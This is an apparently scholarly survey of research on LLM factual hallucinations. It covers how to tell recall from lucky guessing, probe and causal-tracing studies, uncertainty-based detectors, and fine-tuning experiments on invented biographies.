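The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using two sets of instructions. One asked only for an answer, and the other also invited the model to say "I don't know".

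| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to decline | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The researchers built the question set to cover all the categories, so these shares don't show how common each error is in ordinary use. The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. Adding one instruction relabelled most confabulations as expressed uncertainty, although the original answers hadn't changed. The model no longer counts as hallucinating on those questions, even where a user would have seen a confident invention.

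Conversely, if a model first says "I don't know" and later answers one paraphrase correctly, the formal definition labels the question a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination even though the original response was a refusal. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own principle that hallucinations are confident errors. The labels describe how a model handles a question under many conditions, so an evaluator who wants to classify the original answer has to record separately whether it was confident.

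The labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, when their agreement with the labels from all 30 reaches a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. Across decoding settings, Llama's responses were identical only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. More variations can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because an earlier correct answer still counts. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible. This limit holds only if none of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

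### What the labels predict

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave each method only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by measuring the model's uncertainty. The table shows the average results for these seven, with the labels from both sets of instructions. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score indicates that a hallucination is more likely. The miss rate is the share of incorrect responses that the method failed to flag.

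| Measure | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, answer only | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean score, with an invitation to decline | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Miss rate, answer only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Miss rate, with an invitation to decline | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which isn't a hallucination under this taxonomy. A detector could therefore look successful mainly by flagging questions on which the model already expresses uncertainty. The comparison between confabulations and semantic illusions is less certain. With the answer-only instructions, the detectors missed both about equally often. When the model was invited to decline, they missed half the confabulations, but only 4% of the questions were still labeled as confabulations. The miss rates also varied widely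 among the seven methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points.

Methods that measure uncertainty from a model's internal signals detected confabulations better than methods that look for uncertain wording in the answer, since confident answers contain no such wording.

The largest difference was in correcting errors. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations and more of the semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two types need different remedies.

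Part of this difference follows from the definitions. A program that only replaced each question with a random paraphrase from the test set would correct some semantic illusions but no confabulations. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the difference also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing. This shows that the labels predict something beyond the exact prompts used to assign them. The model may still not have stored the answers to the semantic illusions, because questions with easily guessed answers would also be easier to correct.

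### How often a guesser would pass

A rule that counts a single success is very sensitive to luck. If each guess has a probability *p* of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of getting at least one of 30 tries right. Its error would then usually count as a semantic illusion, even though the model had not stored the fact. The full test by Kim and colleagues combines 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five decoding settings, which gives 450 tries.

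| Chance that each guess is right | 10 tries | 30 tries | 450 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 36% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures overstate how often guessing would succeed, because real attempts aren't independent. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase gains nothing from more tries. The figures apply best to models whose answers vary a lot, and high variation is a common sign of guessing.

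The reported success rates are low enough that lucky guessing is a serious possibility. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the variations correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A guesser with a 5% chance per try would get four or more right only about 6% of the time, so guessing at that rate is unlikely to explain the median result. But a guesser with a 15% chance would typically get four or five right, and a question about a decade or a common nationality may well be that easy to guess.

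Kim and colleagues argue that correct answers reflect accessible knowledge because the paraphrases add no information. They compared the log probability of the gold answer, *A*, after a paraphrase, *V*, with its log probability after the original question, *Q*:

Δ*I* = log *P*(*A* | *V*) − log *P*(*A* | *Q*).

The average difference was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence that the paraphrases didn't contain hints, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because a guesser that names a different occupation each time can eventually say "journalist" without a hint. The researchers also point out that only the semantic illusions received correct answers, but this follows from how they defined the category.

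WikiProfile's majority rule protects much better against this kind of luck. A guesser with a 5% chance per answer would get five or more out of eight right less than once in 50,000 questions. Even with a 30% chance, it would pass only 6% of the time. The rule also explains why the two studies seem to conflict. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings, while Kim and colleagues found that varying the prompt could fix most errors. Calderon and colleagues compared overall pass rates, so facts that became easier with new wording could cancel out facts that became harder. Kim and colleagues counted any success, even one correct answer among many wrong ones.

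A stricter rule can also miss weak memories. A model that weakly remembers a fact may give the right answer in only two of eight tries, and the majority rule would treat that memory as absent. An evaluator could avoid a fixed threshold by comparing how often the model gives the right answer with how often it would give that answer by guessing. To estimate the guessing rate for Scott McGrew's occupation, the evaluator could ask the same model about the occupations of invented people with similar names. If it answers "journalist" for 5% of them, about eight "journalist" answers in 160 tries would be unsurprising for McGrew, while 40 would suggest that the model had stored something about him. The comparison would be less reliable if his name contained a clue that the invented names lacked, because a model that guesses from such a clue can repeat the same correct answer every time.

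## Internal signals of recall and guessing

When asked where the writer Astrid Lindgren was born, a model may answer "Sweden" because it learned the fact or because her name looks Swedish. Rephrasing the question doesn't separate these two cases, since every paraphrase contains the same name. Some researchers therefore look for a difference in the model's internal computations. This requires access to the parameters, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

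### Right answers from a surname

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) sorts a model's completions of short prompts into four scenarios. The examples in the table come from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Scenario | How the researchers select examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | The prompt doesn't call for a fact | "Benjamin later joined a number of": "other" |
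| Guesswork | The answer appears for only one wording, and the subject is little known | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" (the gold answer is Philadelphia) |
| Heuristics | The same answer appears for at least five wordings, but the subject is invented | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" |
| Exact recall | The same correct answer appears for at least five wordings, the subject is well known, and no shortcut explains the answer | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

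An answer "appears" if it is among the model's three most probable next tokens. A subject counts as well known if its Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views by the researchers' measure for 2019.

Three filters check for shortcuts. The name filter gives the model only the person's name and prompts it for a country or city where that name is common. The prompt filter replaces the name with a word such as "he" or "she" and checks whether the model still favours the same answer. The overlap filter checks for answers copied from the name itself, as when GPT-2 XL wrote that an invented person, Olre Hellspirit, was originally from "Hell".

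A model can complete statements about the invented subjects consistently, even though it has no facts about them to recall. GPT-2 XL produced 8,352 completions that were consistent across wordings and that the filters traced to a single shortcut. In another 1,771 cases it was just as consistent, but the filters found no shortcut. For example, it connected the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

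Saynova and colleagues used the same filters to audit CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that researchers often use to study where models store knowledge. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of the prompts correctly, and earlier studies treated these as facts the model knows.

| Result of the audit | Items |
|---|---|
| Probably heuristic | 510 |
| Probably exact recall | 478 |
| Neither | 221 |

Of the 510 heuristic items, the filters flagged 335 for the prompt's wording, 155 for the person's name and 20 for both. Most of the 221 items in the last row are about little-known subjects for which the filters found no shortcut.

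These counts are rough and may err in either direction. A filter shows only that a shortcut was available, and a model may well have learned the nationality of a Korean actor who has a Korean name. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't test for guesswork, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. Eight prompts are also faulty because they contain the word "not", so GPT-2 XL gets credit for writing that the language of Louis Bonaparte "is not the language of the French".

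### Tracing an answer through the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activations separately.

Causal tracing tests which activations an answer depends on. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

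1. The model completes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations and the probability of its answer.
2. They add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually makes the answer less probable.
3. They keep the noise but restore the recorded activations at one token and layer, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

The result for each position is

share recovered = (*P*restored − *P*noised) / |*P*normal − *P*noised|.

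If the answer has a probability of 0.60 in the normal run, 0.10 with noise and 0.40 after the restoration, that position recovers 60% of the loss.

For exact recall, the largest effect came from the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier researchers had also found the largest effect there and concluded that these MLPs retrieve stored facts. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristics, no single position was decisive.

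A second test blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject's name. The probability of the answer fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, and hardly at all for heuristics. The result for heuristics fits the idea that the model has nothing to retrieve about an invented person, although it is odd that a guess from a surname depends so little on it. Part of the explanation is that the heuristics include two kinds of shortcut. Blocking the name slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names and raised that of answers based on the wording of the prompt.

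The researchers then mixed the three kinds of factual completion in roughly equal parts. The average result looked like exact recall, although about two-thirds of the sample came from the other two kinds. A study that averages over all correct answers can therefore find the pattern typical of recall even if many of those answers were guesses.

Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify single answers from the tracing results. It picked the right scenario out of four in 72–78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. When it labelled a GPT-2 XL completion as exact recall, it was right 80% of the time (180 of 225).

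This accuracy probably overstates how well the method separates recall from guessing. The exact-recall examples all concern well-known subjects, the guesswork examples little-known ones, and the heuristic examples invented ones, so a classifier could do well just by detecting whether the name is familiar. A harder test would compare facts a model recalls about famous people with facts it guesses about equally famous people. The tracing patterns also differed between high- and low-probability answers, which the researchers take as a sign that their confidence measure needs work.

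### Probes and facts a model doesn't say

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples, such as correct and incorrect answers, and then test the probe on new examples. Training the probe doesn't change the model's own parameters.

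Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model's activations reflect better than its answers do. They measure knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

If a question has two correct wordings and five wrong answers, there are ten pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and a method that scores the correct answer higher in eight of them has a *K* of 0.8. *K* can be calculated for any method of scoring answers. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, including the probability that it says "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal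 method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

The test had about 1,700 questions from Wikidata about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. They tested three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 sampled ones, which a judge model graded. The gold answer was missing from the list for 64% of the questions, so they added it. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

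The probe ranked answers better than any external method for all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%. For example, the gap would be 40% if the best external method ordered 50% of the pairs correctly and the probe ordered 70%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Repeated questioning would classify these facts as unknown, but if the probe is right, the errors are closer to recall failures.

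Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 12% relative to the model's most probable answer, which gives some support to this reading. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy could rise by another 40% if the model also sampled the correct answers that it currently never produces but the probe would rank first.

Some of the gap between the probe and the external methods may come from training. The probe learned from about 2,000 marked questions on the same four relations, while the external methods had no such training, so it may have learned what correct answers are like in general, for example that they tend to be names of real authors. The gold answer can also come first by luck. A random ranking puts it first one time in ten when there are nine different wrong candidates and one time in a hundred when there are 99, so the 9% figure is most convincing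 for questions on which the model gave many different wrong answers. One could check for both problems by adding the name of another real author who also never appeared in the samples and counting how often the probe ranks that name first.

Even a sound result would show only that the model recognizes the right name, not that it can recall it. The model must store some link between the book and its author for the right name to stand out, but that link may be too weak for the model to produce the name unaided. WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions reveal the same kind of partial knowledge without access to the activations.

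### Familiar names and real associations

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded to names that the model could recall facts about, and others to names that it didn't know.

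When the researchers strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature, the model declined questions about people it knew. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Both features came from a model without chatbot training but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chatbot training seems to have used an existing signal.

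However, an active familiar-name feature doesn't show that the model can recall the requested fact. The feature would also be active when a model recognizes a footballer's name but has to guess his shirt number, and it may make the guess more likely by suppressing a refusal.

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) compares wrong answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject with wrong answers that don't. For example, a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong, but it has learned many connections between Obama and Chicago. Naming a city with little connection to him would be an error of the second kind. The study found that errors of the first kind involve the same internal recall process as correct answers and have overlapping activations. Errors of the second kind had distinct activations and were easier to detect.

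Under Bang and colleagues' definition, "Chicago" would still be an extrinsic hallucination if nothing in the training data gave it as Obama's birthplace. The model recalled a real association between Obama and Chicago but wrongly used it to answer a question about where he was born. A recall detector would miss this error even if it worked correctly, because recall did take place.

The finding seems to conflict with *Inside-Out*, in which activations helped to identify correct answers, because the two studies used activations for different tasks. A probe in *Inside-Out* only needs to rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" for the same question, while a hallucination detector has to decide whether "Chicago" is wrong without seeing a better answer, using the same threshold for every question.

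### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi et al., 2024) separates errors where the model lacks the fact from errors where it has the fact but still answers wrongly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) also classifies errors by the model's certainty, which gives four types.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
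| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They count any answer that differs from the gold answer as a hallucination. The "uninformed guess" cell therefore covers both confident fabrications and false or outdated claims the model learned in training. "Tokyo, 2021" and "Cape Town" could both fall in this cell, so the two axes don't separate recall from fabrication when the recalled claim is false.

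Simhi and colleagues built a separate dataset for each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a model consistently failed under direct prompts, they classified the fact as missing. If it consistently succeeded, they looked for other prompts with the same meaning that led to a wrong answer, and classified those errors as occurring despite knowledge. The models differed in which facts they got wrong this way, even among facts they all had.

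These labels are based on the models' answers, so Simhi and colleagues checked them with steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers, in this case to make correct answers more likely. They reason that steering can help only if the model has the fact. Steering reduced errors labeled as occurring despite knowledge by as much as 22%, while improvement on errors labeled as due to missing knowledge stayed below 8%.

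This supports the labels for groups of questions but is weak evidence about any single question. Even in the best case, about four in five of the errors despite knowledge remained. With steering, the model also answered correctly on a few facts labelled as missing, either because it had them after all or because it guessed. Simhi and colleagues had provoked the errors despite knowledge by changing the prompt, so steering may have produced the difference partly by undoing the prompt's effect. The labels also require consistent success or consistent failure, so the check leaves out facts that a model gets right only occasionally, for which repeated questioning is least reliable.

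In certainty misalignment, a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it has the right one. This is the worst case for any method that relies on uncertainty. Simhi and colleagues found it in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, at rates from 9% to 43%, and these errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations. Some existing methods of reducing hallucinations did well on average but failed disproportionately on these errors. Probes trained specifically to find these errors did better than the general methods, but by only 1% to 5%.

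### Uncertainty as a sign of guessing

Many detectors don't try to establish what a model knows. They measure how uncertain it is, on the assumption that a model wavers more when it makes something up. Semantic entropy is a common example. The evaluator samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and in the simplest version calculates

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers that all mean the same give an entropy of 0, and ten different answers give about 2.3.

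Studies usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*The Map of Misbelief* compares semantic entropy with RAUQ, a method that combines token probabilities with the attention from each new token to the one before it. Earlier work had found that, in certain parts of a model, this attention tends to drop when the answer is going wrong. The study adds versions of RAUQ that include attention to the whole prompt. On two HalluLens tasks, PreciseWikiQA and the recombined names, semantic entropy detected hallucinations best across six open models. The attention-based versions did better on intrinsic hallucinations. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer from passages that contradicted themselves, semantic entropy had an AUROC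 of 0.47, while the best attention-based version reached 0.72. Semantic entropy can miss such errors because a model may misread a passage the same way each time and repeat the same wrong answer.

The researchers tuned one setting of the attention-based methods on these same benchmarks, which gave those methods an advantage. Semantic entropy still came first on extrinsic hallucinations, which makes its lead there more credible. However, the study pools questions from different tasks before calculating the scores. A detector may therefore raise its score by distinguishing questions about invented names from ordinary questions, even if it isn't good at spotting errors within either task.

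Agnimo and colleagues evaluate each task separately. They tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three older models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The table gives the AUROC of five of these measures, averaged over the three models, with answer length as a baseline. For LongWiki, an answer counts as an error if its F1 is below 0.5.

| Measure | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
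| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Model's judgement that its answer is true | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Length of the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability ignores alternative tokens that would leave a claim's meaning unchanged. Semantic density measures how close in meaning an answer is to other sampled answers. It did well on short questions but worse than chance on prompts about invented things, where answer length was a much better predictor. Asking these models whether their own answers were true did not help on any of the three tasks.

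The best measure on one task was often poor on another. For a given model, the rankings of the measures on two different tasks had an average rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13. Rankings were more consistent between models on the same task, with correlations of 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA and 0.71 for LongWiki but 0.30 for NonExistentRefusal. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that no measure works as a general detector of hallucinations. Their results may not hold for newer models, since the three models tested gave wrong answers to about 86–93% of the PreciseWikiQA questions they attempted.

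A low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that a measure is bad at detecting guesses, because PreciseWikiQA labels an answer by whether it matches the gold answer. A measure that flagged every guess and nothing else would still have an AUROC below 1. It would flag the lucky guess "Paris, 2024", which counts as correct, and pass the recalled but outdated "Tokyo, 2021", which counts as wrong. This matters more for weaker models, because a larger share of their few correct answers are likely to be lucky guesses.

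NonExistentRefusal doesn't have this problem, but Agnimo and colleagues note that accepting an invented thing as real is not a direct measure of fabrication.

### What the labels let a probe establish

The same difficulty affects probes. A probe learns whatever distinguishes examples with one label from examples with another. If the labels come from repeated questioning, a probe that predicts them well shows that the activations contain information about how the model will answer, but not that the labels are correct.

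Suppose that a behavioural test classifies 1,000 facts as known, but the model guessed 100 of them from the names. A probe that detected stored facts perfectly would disagree with the test on those 100 and appear to be 90% accurate. A probe that agreed with the test on 970 facts would appear to be 97% accurate, even though it misclassified at least 70 guesses as knowledge. Testing the probes on new facts doesn't fix this if the labels come from the same test, because they contain the same kind of mistake.

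Labels from outside the model's behaviour avoid this circularity but may measure something other than recall. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trains probes to predict whether a reference document supports a claim, then uses them to choose which of a model's own claims to include in further training. For Mistral-7B, 76.6% of the claims in new biographies were supported after training on claims selected by the probe, compared with 69.5% after training on claims selected by checking the documents directly. The probe's labels came from that same document check, so the probe had evidently learned something useful that wasn't in any single label. The researchers describe this as the model's internal beliefs, but it could also be a preference for safe claims, such as that a politician held office, which are likely to be true of anyone in that position. The labels record only whether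 a document supports a claim, so they can't distinguish claims the model recalled from claims it could reasonably have guessed.

Interventions, such as causal tracing and the steering check in *HACK*, provide better evidence than prediction alone. If restoring or changing certain activations brings back an answer, the answer depended on them in some way, regardless of the labels. But neither method shows whether the activations held the specific fact or only a strong hint, such as the country a surname suggests.

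A model can't recall facts about an invented name, so any it states are guesses. But a probe trained on invented names may learn only to recognize unfamiliar names. Evaluators lack a set of equally familiar names for which they know which facts were in the model's training data. Only someone who chose that data can label the facts with certainty.

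## Training models on invented facts

Experimenters who invent the facts can control which ones a model is trained on. Suppose they make up a thousand people, assign each a university major at random, and train a model on the majors of only 500. No document states the other 500 majors, and nothing about a person predicts them, so if the model names one correctly, it has guessed. Nobody can be this sure about a real fact, because even a thorough corpus search may miss a document that states it in other words.

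A single right answer about a fact in the training data may still be a guess, but the experimenter knows how often each fact appeared there and in what words.

### Three thousand invented people

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented people to study how learning new facts affects a model's answers about older ones. They created 3,000 people, combining English first names with Chinese surnames so that they were unlikely to match anyone real. They gave each person a birth year, a death year, a major and a university, and split the people into three groups.

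| Group | People | Biographies in the first stage | Questions in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1,000 | 50 rewordings of each | Yes |
| Test | 1,000 | 5 to 50 rewordings of each | No |
| Unknown | 1,000 | None | Only in the altered versions |

The experiment had four steps:

1. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the biographies of the known and test people.
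2. They fine-tuned a baseline version on questions about all four attributes of the known people.
3. They fine-tuned four altered versions. In each, questions about unknown people replaced all the questions on one attribute.
4. They asked every version about the test people.

The table shows accuracy on the attribute for which the altered version had learned only new facts.

| Attribute | Baseline | Altered version |
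|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by more than half in every row. On the other three attributes it never fell by more than 3.2 percentage points, and on real questions from Wikidata it fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%.

The training data stated every test person's birth year at least five times, yet the baseline version got 45% of the birth years wrong. Because the experiment was designed to satisfy the coverage assumption, missing training data can't explain these errors.

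Accuracy on the affected attribute also fell in larger models. The average drop relative to the baseline was 81% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the larger models more briefly and with smaller updates, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

The new facts might have overwritten the old ones, or the model might have kept the old facts but failed to recall them. A further experiment supports the second explanation. Dang and colleagues trained a model on questions about all four attributes of unknown people, then finished with questions about known people, which made up 20% of the total. Accuracy on the test people came close to the baseline and was higher than when the researchers shuffled the same questions together. The final questions didn't mention the test people, and one invented person's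 major can't be inferred from another's, so the model must have kept most of the facts that the baseline version could recall.

Dang and colleagues link the failures to attention. After training on unknown people, the model's attention to the person's name was weaker when it began its answer. Penalizing changes in the attention layers reduced the errors on the affected attribute, and this is better evidence for the link than the correlation alone.

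Errors also spread to other questions, and wording mattered more than meaning. In tests with reasoning questions, such as whether someone's birth year was odd, the average drop for questions with the same meaning was 18.8% when the words were similar and 6.7% when they were different. Rewording a question can therefore avoid a recall failure that fine-tuning caused.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

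Gekhman and colleagues studied the same problem in 2024 with real facts, because they worried that invented ones might behave differently. They sorted facts into their four categories, from highly known to unknown, using PaLM 2-S's repeated answers. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested them on questions about other subjects.

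The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when a copy had learned most of its known examples but few of its unknown ones. After 50 passes, each copy answered every training question correctly. The table compares two copies at peak accuracy and after 50 passes, one trained only on highly known facts and the other only on unknown facts.

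| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training did almost no harm when the facts were familiar, so it can't by itself explain the loss in the second row.

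The researchers summarized all their runs with a linear equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*.

*K* is the number of known examples that the copy has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy in that experiment fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The equation was estimated from the same runs, so this agreement checks only how well it fits them. The pattern also held for kinds of question absent from the training set, though the coefficients were smaller.

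Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. At its peak, a copy trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That made it right on 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%, compared with 43% and 57% for the copy that answered everything. After 50 passes through the training data, its accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8%.

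Because these facts are real, the label "unknown" depends on the model's answers, not its training data. The researchers also count a lost fact and a failed recall as the same kind of hallucination. Dang and colleagues could show that many of the old facts had survived because they used invented biographies.

### How a biography becomes a retrievable fact

In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li developed the method of training models on invented biographies. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, credit them with showing that varied wording is crucial. A model trained on only one wording of a fact may learn to reproduce that wording without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding "celebrities", people with several biographies each, helped the model learn about people who had only one.

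Zucchet and colleagues adapted this method to follow learning from the start. They trained their models from scratch on biographies alone, and most of the models had 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each invented person has six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Every attribute has 25 sentence templates. Each person's training biographies use 20 of these in random order, and the other five are reserved for testing, so a model can't succeed by repeating a sentence it has seen.

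The researchers measured the model's loss, which for a single answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct value. A model that has learned only that there are 100 equally common majors assigns each a probability of 0.01, so its loss is ln 100, or about 4.61. The researchers call this loss the no-knowledge baseline. An average loss below it shows that the model has learned something about particular people.

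Learning went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned which values were possible and how common they were, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline.
2. The loss stayed there for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. During this plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that connect a name with the attribute in question.
3. The model began to learn facts about individuals, and the loss fell below the baseline.

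To test the role of attention, the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. The three stages also appeared in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters.

The model began to hallucinate in the third stage, as it gained knowledge. When it was given a name absent from its training data, it began to assign high probabilities to particular wrong values. If it assigns 70% to one major and divides the rest evenly among the other 99, it will be right one time in a hundred, the same as guessing at random, but its average loss will be about 5.7 instead of 4.6. The change from an even spread to a confident invention is therefore visible in the loss on withheld facts but not in the accuracy. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so its uncertainty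 partly indicated which facts it had.

Later fine-tuning on new people made the model's performance on the original people collapse within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in the original biographies reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and they reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention. They conclude that the new facts corrupted stored ones. Dang and colleagues found that attention to names weakened but the facts survived. The settings differ a good deal, since Zucchet and colleagues trained tiny models only on biographies, while Dang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on short questions. In the recovery experiments, the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues mixed in restated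 the old facts, so the model could have relearned them, whereas Dang and colleagues' final questions could not have taught the model about the test people. Dang and colleagues' result is strong evidence of recall failure in their own setting, but it doesn't rule out overwriting in others.

### Correcting a score for lucky guesses

If a withheld attribute has *k* equally likely values, a guess is right 1/*k* of the time on average, even if the model gives the same answer for every person. For example, a model that always answers "Dentistry" is right about 2% of the time when there are 50 equally common majors.

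The same guessing inflates scores on facts that were in the training data. Suppose a model recalls a share *r* of the facts and guesses the rest. Its accuracy, *a*, will be

*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*,

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

One of Dang and colleagues' reasoning questions asks whether two people's majors belong to the same field. They kept "yes" and "no" answers roughly balanced, so *k* is 2. The baseline version was right 77.6% of the time, which gives

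*r* = (0.776 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.552.

After training on unknown people, accuracy was 57.3%, and *r*, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing, was only 0.146. Accuracy fell by about a quarter, while *r* fell by about three-quarters. Roughly 75% of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses.

The correction matters much less when there are many possible values. On the direct question about a person's major, the score of 24.4% becomes 22.9%, assuming the researchers drew the 50 majors evenly. About 6% of the correct answers would then be lucky guesses. The formula estimates how many answers were guesses, but it can't identify which ones.

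The formula also assumes that a model has stored either the exact fact or nothing about it. The 50 majors belong to ten fields of five majors each. A model that had stored everyone's field but nobody's major could guess among the five majors in each person's field and be right 20% of the time. The formula would then give a recall rate of 18%, although the model had recalled no majors.

Real attributes rarely have equally common values. If 30% of people studied business, a model can get 30% right by always answering "business", however many majors exist. An experimenter can measure accuracy on withheld facts and use that figure in place of 1/*k*. The withheld facts should be about people whose names are as familiar to the model as everyone else's. For example, half the biographies could omit only the major. A detector tested on these people couldn't succeed by recognizing unfamiliar names,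 which was the weakness of the tests of internal signals.

Dang and colleagues' data would allow a version of this test. The model that learned the unknown people's birth years wasn't trained on their majors, so any correct major would be a guess about a name in its training data. The researchers don't report scores for these withheld attributes.

### From invented biographies to web text

Invented biographies are much tidier than a web corpus. Their facts are arbitrary, like those in Kalai and Vempala's bound, and their sources don't contradict each other. On the web, a surname may suggest a birthplace, one article may imply what another states, and a few facts appear thousands of times more often than the rest.

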